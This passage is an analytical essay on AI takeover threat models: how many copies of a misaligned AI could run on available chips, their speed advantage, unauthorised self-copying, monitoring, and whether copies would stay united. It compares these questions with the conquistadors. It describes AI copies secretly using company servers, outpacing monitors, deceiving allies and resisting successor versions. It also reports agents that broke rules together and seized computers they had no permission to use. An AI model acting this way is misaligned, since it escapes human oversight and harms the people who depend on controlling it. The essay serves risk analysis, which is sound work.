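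Copies can pass on what they learn, most simply by writing notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their unauthorised message boards. A developer can also train a model on the experience of many copies and then give all of them the new weights, whereas Pizarro had to learn from Cortés by talking to him. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the fictional company OpenBrain updates its copies this way every day.

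If someone switches off one copy of an AI system, an identical one can start from the same weights. But the new copy will not know what the old one learned about a particular ally unless the old one saved it. And if one copy misjudges a general's loyalty and the others accept its notes, they will all make the same mistake.

### How many copies could run

A rough estimate of the number of copies starts from the computers that trained the model. Once training ends, its developer can use them to run it instead. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took, and

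copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year).

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning to argue that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity. He assumed that the first AI able to do nearly any remote worker's job would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

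The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky adapted them from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. His figure for the compute needed to run each copy was a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training compute, the result falls to about 32 million copies. His figure for training compute was about ten times the report's forecast of what a project could use in 2036. Karnofsky wrote that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would have given him even more copies, presumably because they also include a much higher training requirement.

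A reader objected that a developer might spend nearly its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise the money for a speculative training run could probably raise as much again once the run had worked.

Developers have since trained very capable models with far less computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post for Anthropic by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says most Claude models released that year took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) says some of these models set new performance records. Many Claude models took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest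 models to have used more.

Suppose a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and each copy needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second to run. The formula then gives about 300,000 copies running for a year, a thousandth of Karnofsky's number. The figure for running each copy is a reasonable guess, because Nesov estimates that one line of Claude models uses about 450 billion parameters (weights) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes about two operations, so producing ten tokens a second would need about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. *AI 2027* treats ten words a second as the speed of human thought.

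### The chips within reach

The computing power an AI can reach limits how many copies of it could run, and training compute is a poor guide to that limit. If a developer learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the formula would give a tenth as many copies, even though the developer would have as many chips as before.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI companies and cloud providers worldwide had the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so all 16 million running at full speed could have done 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two hours.

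Chips run models well below full speed because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory. At a tenth of full speed, each H100 could support ten of the illustrative copies. Four million H100s could then run 40 million copies, and 16 million could run 160 million. An AI with secret access to 1,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies, which is still a large staff for a conspiracy but far too few to replace the human workforce the AI would depend on.

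Memory also sets a minimum on the hardware needed to run a model. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes in compressed form. It lists an H100 GPU as holding about 90 gigabytes, so loading the weights would take at least 56 of them. Many copies can then share the loaded weights, so the next few hundred need little extra hardware. Scattered home computers would be of little use for a model this large.

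Suitable chips are scarce, and their owners already have uses for them. Epoch AI counts about 48,000 sales so far of Nvidia's two recent types of 72-chip rack. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better hardware and software also let the same computing power run more agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

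A defending government can also run as many copies of its own AI systems as its chips allow, and those systems may be nearly as capable as the attacker. Copying therefore favours whoever controls more chips, which at the start would be humans. But if companies and governments had chosen to use the misaligned model, its copies would already be running on their chips.

### Copies and speed in *AI 2027*

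*AI 2027* describes how OpenBrain, a fictional company that is the first to automate its own research, might use large numbers of copies. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people and so do a year of work every week.

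The match with the 300,000 copies calculated from Kaplan's figure is a coincidence. *AI 2027* bases its number on the company's chips, 6 percent of which run these copies. The copies also work at 50 times human speed, so 300,000 of them do as much thinking as 15 million would at human speed.

A company can choose between more copies and faster ones. In Dean's calculation, 1,000 specialised chips of a type he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The same chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each if the company shared each loaded model among far fewer copies and spread it over more chips. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together they would produce only about a fifteenth as much text. An AI would choose many copies to approach thousands of people, and a few fast ones to respond to an attack on its computers.

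Even in the scenario, this workforce is less useful than it sounds. The 50,000 sped-up programmers make OpenBrain's progress in algorithms only four times as fast, because writing code was just one part of the work. Later, the main constraint is a shortage of chips for experiments. More thinking would likewise do a misaligned AI little good once it was waiting for something else.

The scenario is a detailed guess. Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to automate nearly all human work. Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later by the time they published, and in July 2025 the team pushed back its forecast for a superhuman programmer by about a year and a half. The compute figures may also be wrong. Dean projected that the leading company would use 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>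 operations on the model it trained between July 2025 and February 2026, 40 times Kaplan's ceiling for most of the year's Claude models.

### Copies made without permission

In *AI 2027*, a company runs the copies on purpose. It pays for the chips, knows where the copies are and can stop them. An AI might also start unapproved copies of itself, or a person might steal the weights and run them elsewhere.

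In controlled tests of whether models can copy themselves, some have completed much of the task. These tests are usually easier than a real escape because the test computers lack a company's full defences and nobody is looking for the new copy. After a real escape, the copy would also have to keep paying for chips or keep using someone else's without the owner noticing. The agents in OpenAI's July incident did gain control of computers they had no permission to use, but they were looking for help with a test rather than a place to keep themselves running.

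An AI might do better with the copies its developer was already running than with copies in hiding, because they would have far more chips. Karnofsky suggested that copies on a company's own servers could appear to be working for the company while using the servers for their own purposes. Cortés likewise set out with ships and men he had gathered under the governor's commission. However, the developer could still monitor the copies and shut them down.

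### Allies decide at human speed

An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people has almost a year of thinking time for every week they take to answer. It can use that time to prepare for the replies it might get. But it cannot make an ally's council meet sooner, and an ally that feels rushed may become suspicious.

Suppose an alliance takes 100 days to arrange, and the other side spends 80 of them deliberating. A negotiator 50 times as fast would cut the remaining 20 days to less than half a day, but the alliance would still take more than 80 days. Copying would save much more time. Arranging ten such alliances one after another would take a person 1,000 days, while ten fast copies could arrange them all in about 80.

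Negotiating with many allies at once would save less time if they waited until others had joined or the AI had proved itself, as several Mexican cities did with Cortés. If ten copies negotiated at the same time, none could truthfully say that the other nine had already made alliances. They might claim it anyway, but the ten prospective allies could talk to one another, and conflicting promises would expose the deception.

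Speed may be more useful against the people who monitor an AI. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so OpenBrain uses an older model to help. Dean assumes that a cheaper model would read about half of everything the company's AI systems read and write, using 2 to 4 percent of the company's chips. Human overseers don't have to read at machine speed if a monitor can do it for them, but the monitor has to recognise what it is seeing, and in *AI 2027* Agent-3 struggles to oversee Agent-4.

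### One discovery can expose every copy

Copies of one model share its weaknesses. A question that gets one copy to reveal its aims, or a trick that makes it trust a false message, will probably work on others. Cortés's men differed in experience and temperament, so one of them might notice a danger that another had missed. A developer or an AI can give copies different instructions and memories, but they will still vary less than the same number of people.

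Copies also share a reputation, so if investigators proved that one was working against its users, everyone running the same weights would have reason to suspect theirs. California similarly banned Waymo's whole fleet from freeways, though not every car had misbehaved. Spreading recruitment among copies does not reduce the risk of exposure either, because a thousand copies that approach one person each are about as likely to meet someone who reports them as one copy that approaches a thousand people.

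People can check copies of an AI system against one another. *AI 2027* describes a safety team that gives a model a task, wipes its memory, and gives it the same task in different words. The second copy cannot know what the first one did. If the results differ, the team looks for a reason.

Matching answers from two copies of one AI model are weaker evidence of honesty than matching answers from two unrelated witnesses. The copies reason alike, so they might invent the same lie independently, whereas Spaniards who wanted to tell the same lie had to agree on it beforehand.

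### Whether copies would stay united

The conquistadors fought one another. In Peru, Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro claimed Cusco and seized it in 1537. Pizarro's side defeated and executed him the next year, and in 1541 Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro. In Mexico, Cortés sent Cristóbal de Olid to Honduras in 1524, and Olid renounced Cortés's authority. While Cortés marched after him, the officials he had left in Mexico City fought over who was in charge.

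These feuds did not free the people the Spaniards had conquered. Manco Inca took in several of Almagro's men after their defeat, and they murdered him. Both Spanish factions wanted Spaniards to rule Peru, but they disagreed about which Spaniards should. Quarrels between AI copies would help people only if some copies sided with people, or if the fighting gave people a chance to regain control.

The Spaniards quarrelled largely over land, gold and offices, which one man could have only if another did not. Copies of an AI might have less to fight about if they all wanted the same change in the world, since it would not matter to them which copy brought it about. But if each copy wanted to keep itself running or to succeed at its own task, identical weights would not prevent conflict when only one of them could get what it wanted.

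Copies could also diverge. After a year, a copy advising one government would have different information and instructions from a copy advising that government's enemy, and the two might reach different conclusions about what to do. After retraining, a new version might not share the old version's goals at all. The old version would then have a reason to resist its successor, much as Cortés resisted the captain sent to replace him.

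Two studies from November 2026 show that AI agents don't automatically work well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The single agents' work scored 24 percentage points higher for safety. Agents in teams tested for harms less, found fewer, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers attribute them mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for somebody else. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised the teams' scores by 26 points, closing the gap.

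The other study, *Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, simulated four situations in which people shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone.

The first result suggests that copies of a misaligned AI, working as a group, might neglect parts of a plan that none of them was clearly responsible for, such as keeping it secret. It also suggests that they could address this by putting one copy in charge. The second result suggests that copies advising rival human factions might work against one another if each was really trying to serve its own faction, but might not if they were only pretending to.

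Both results are only weak evidence of how agents would behave in a takeover. The team study measured how safely agents did office-like work, in which they had no reason to betray one another. A team can be careless about harming others and still be loyal to its own members. In the study of shared resources, the agents conflicted because they served different users, so it does not show what agents with a common aim of their own would do. In neither study could agents gain lasting power or lose anything if a teammate informed on them.

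OpenAI's July incident is more relevant because its agents broke rules together over several days. Even the agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face apparently did not warn a human.
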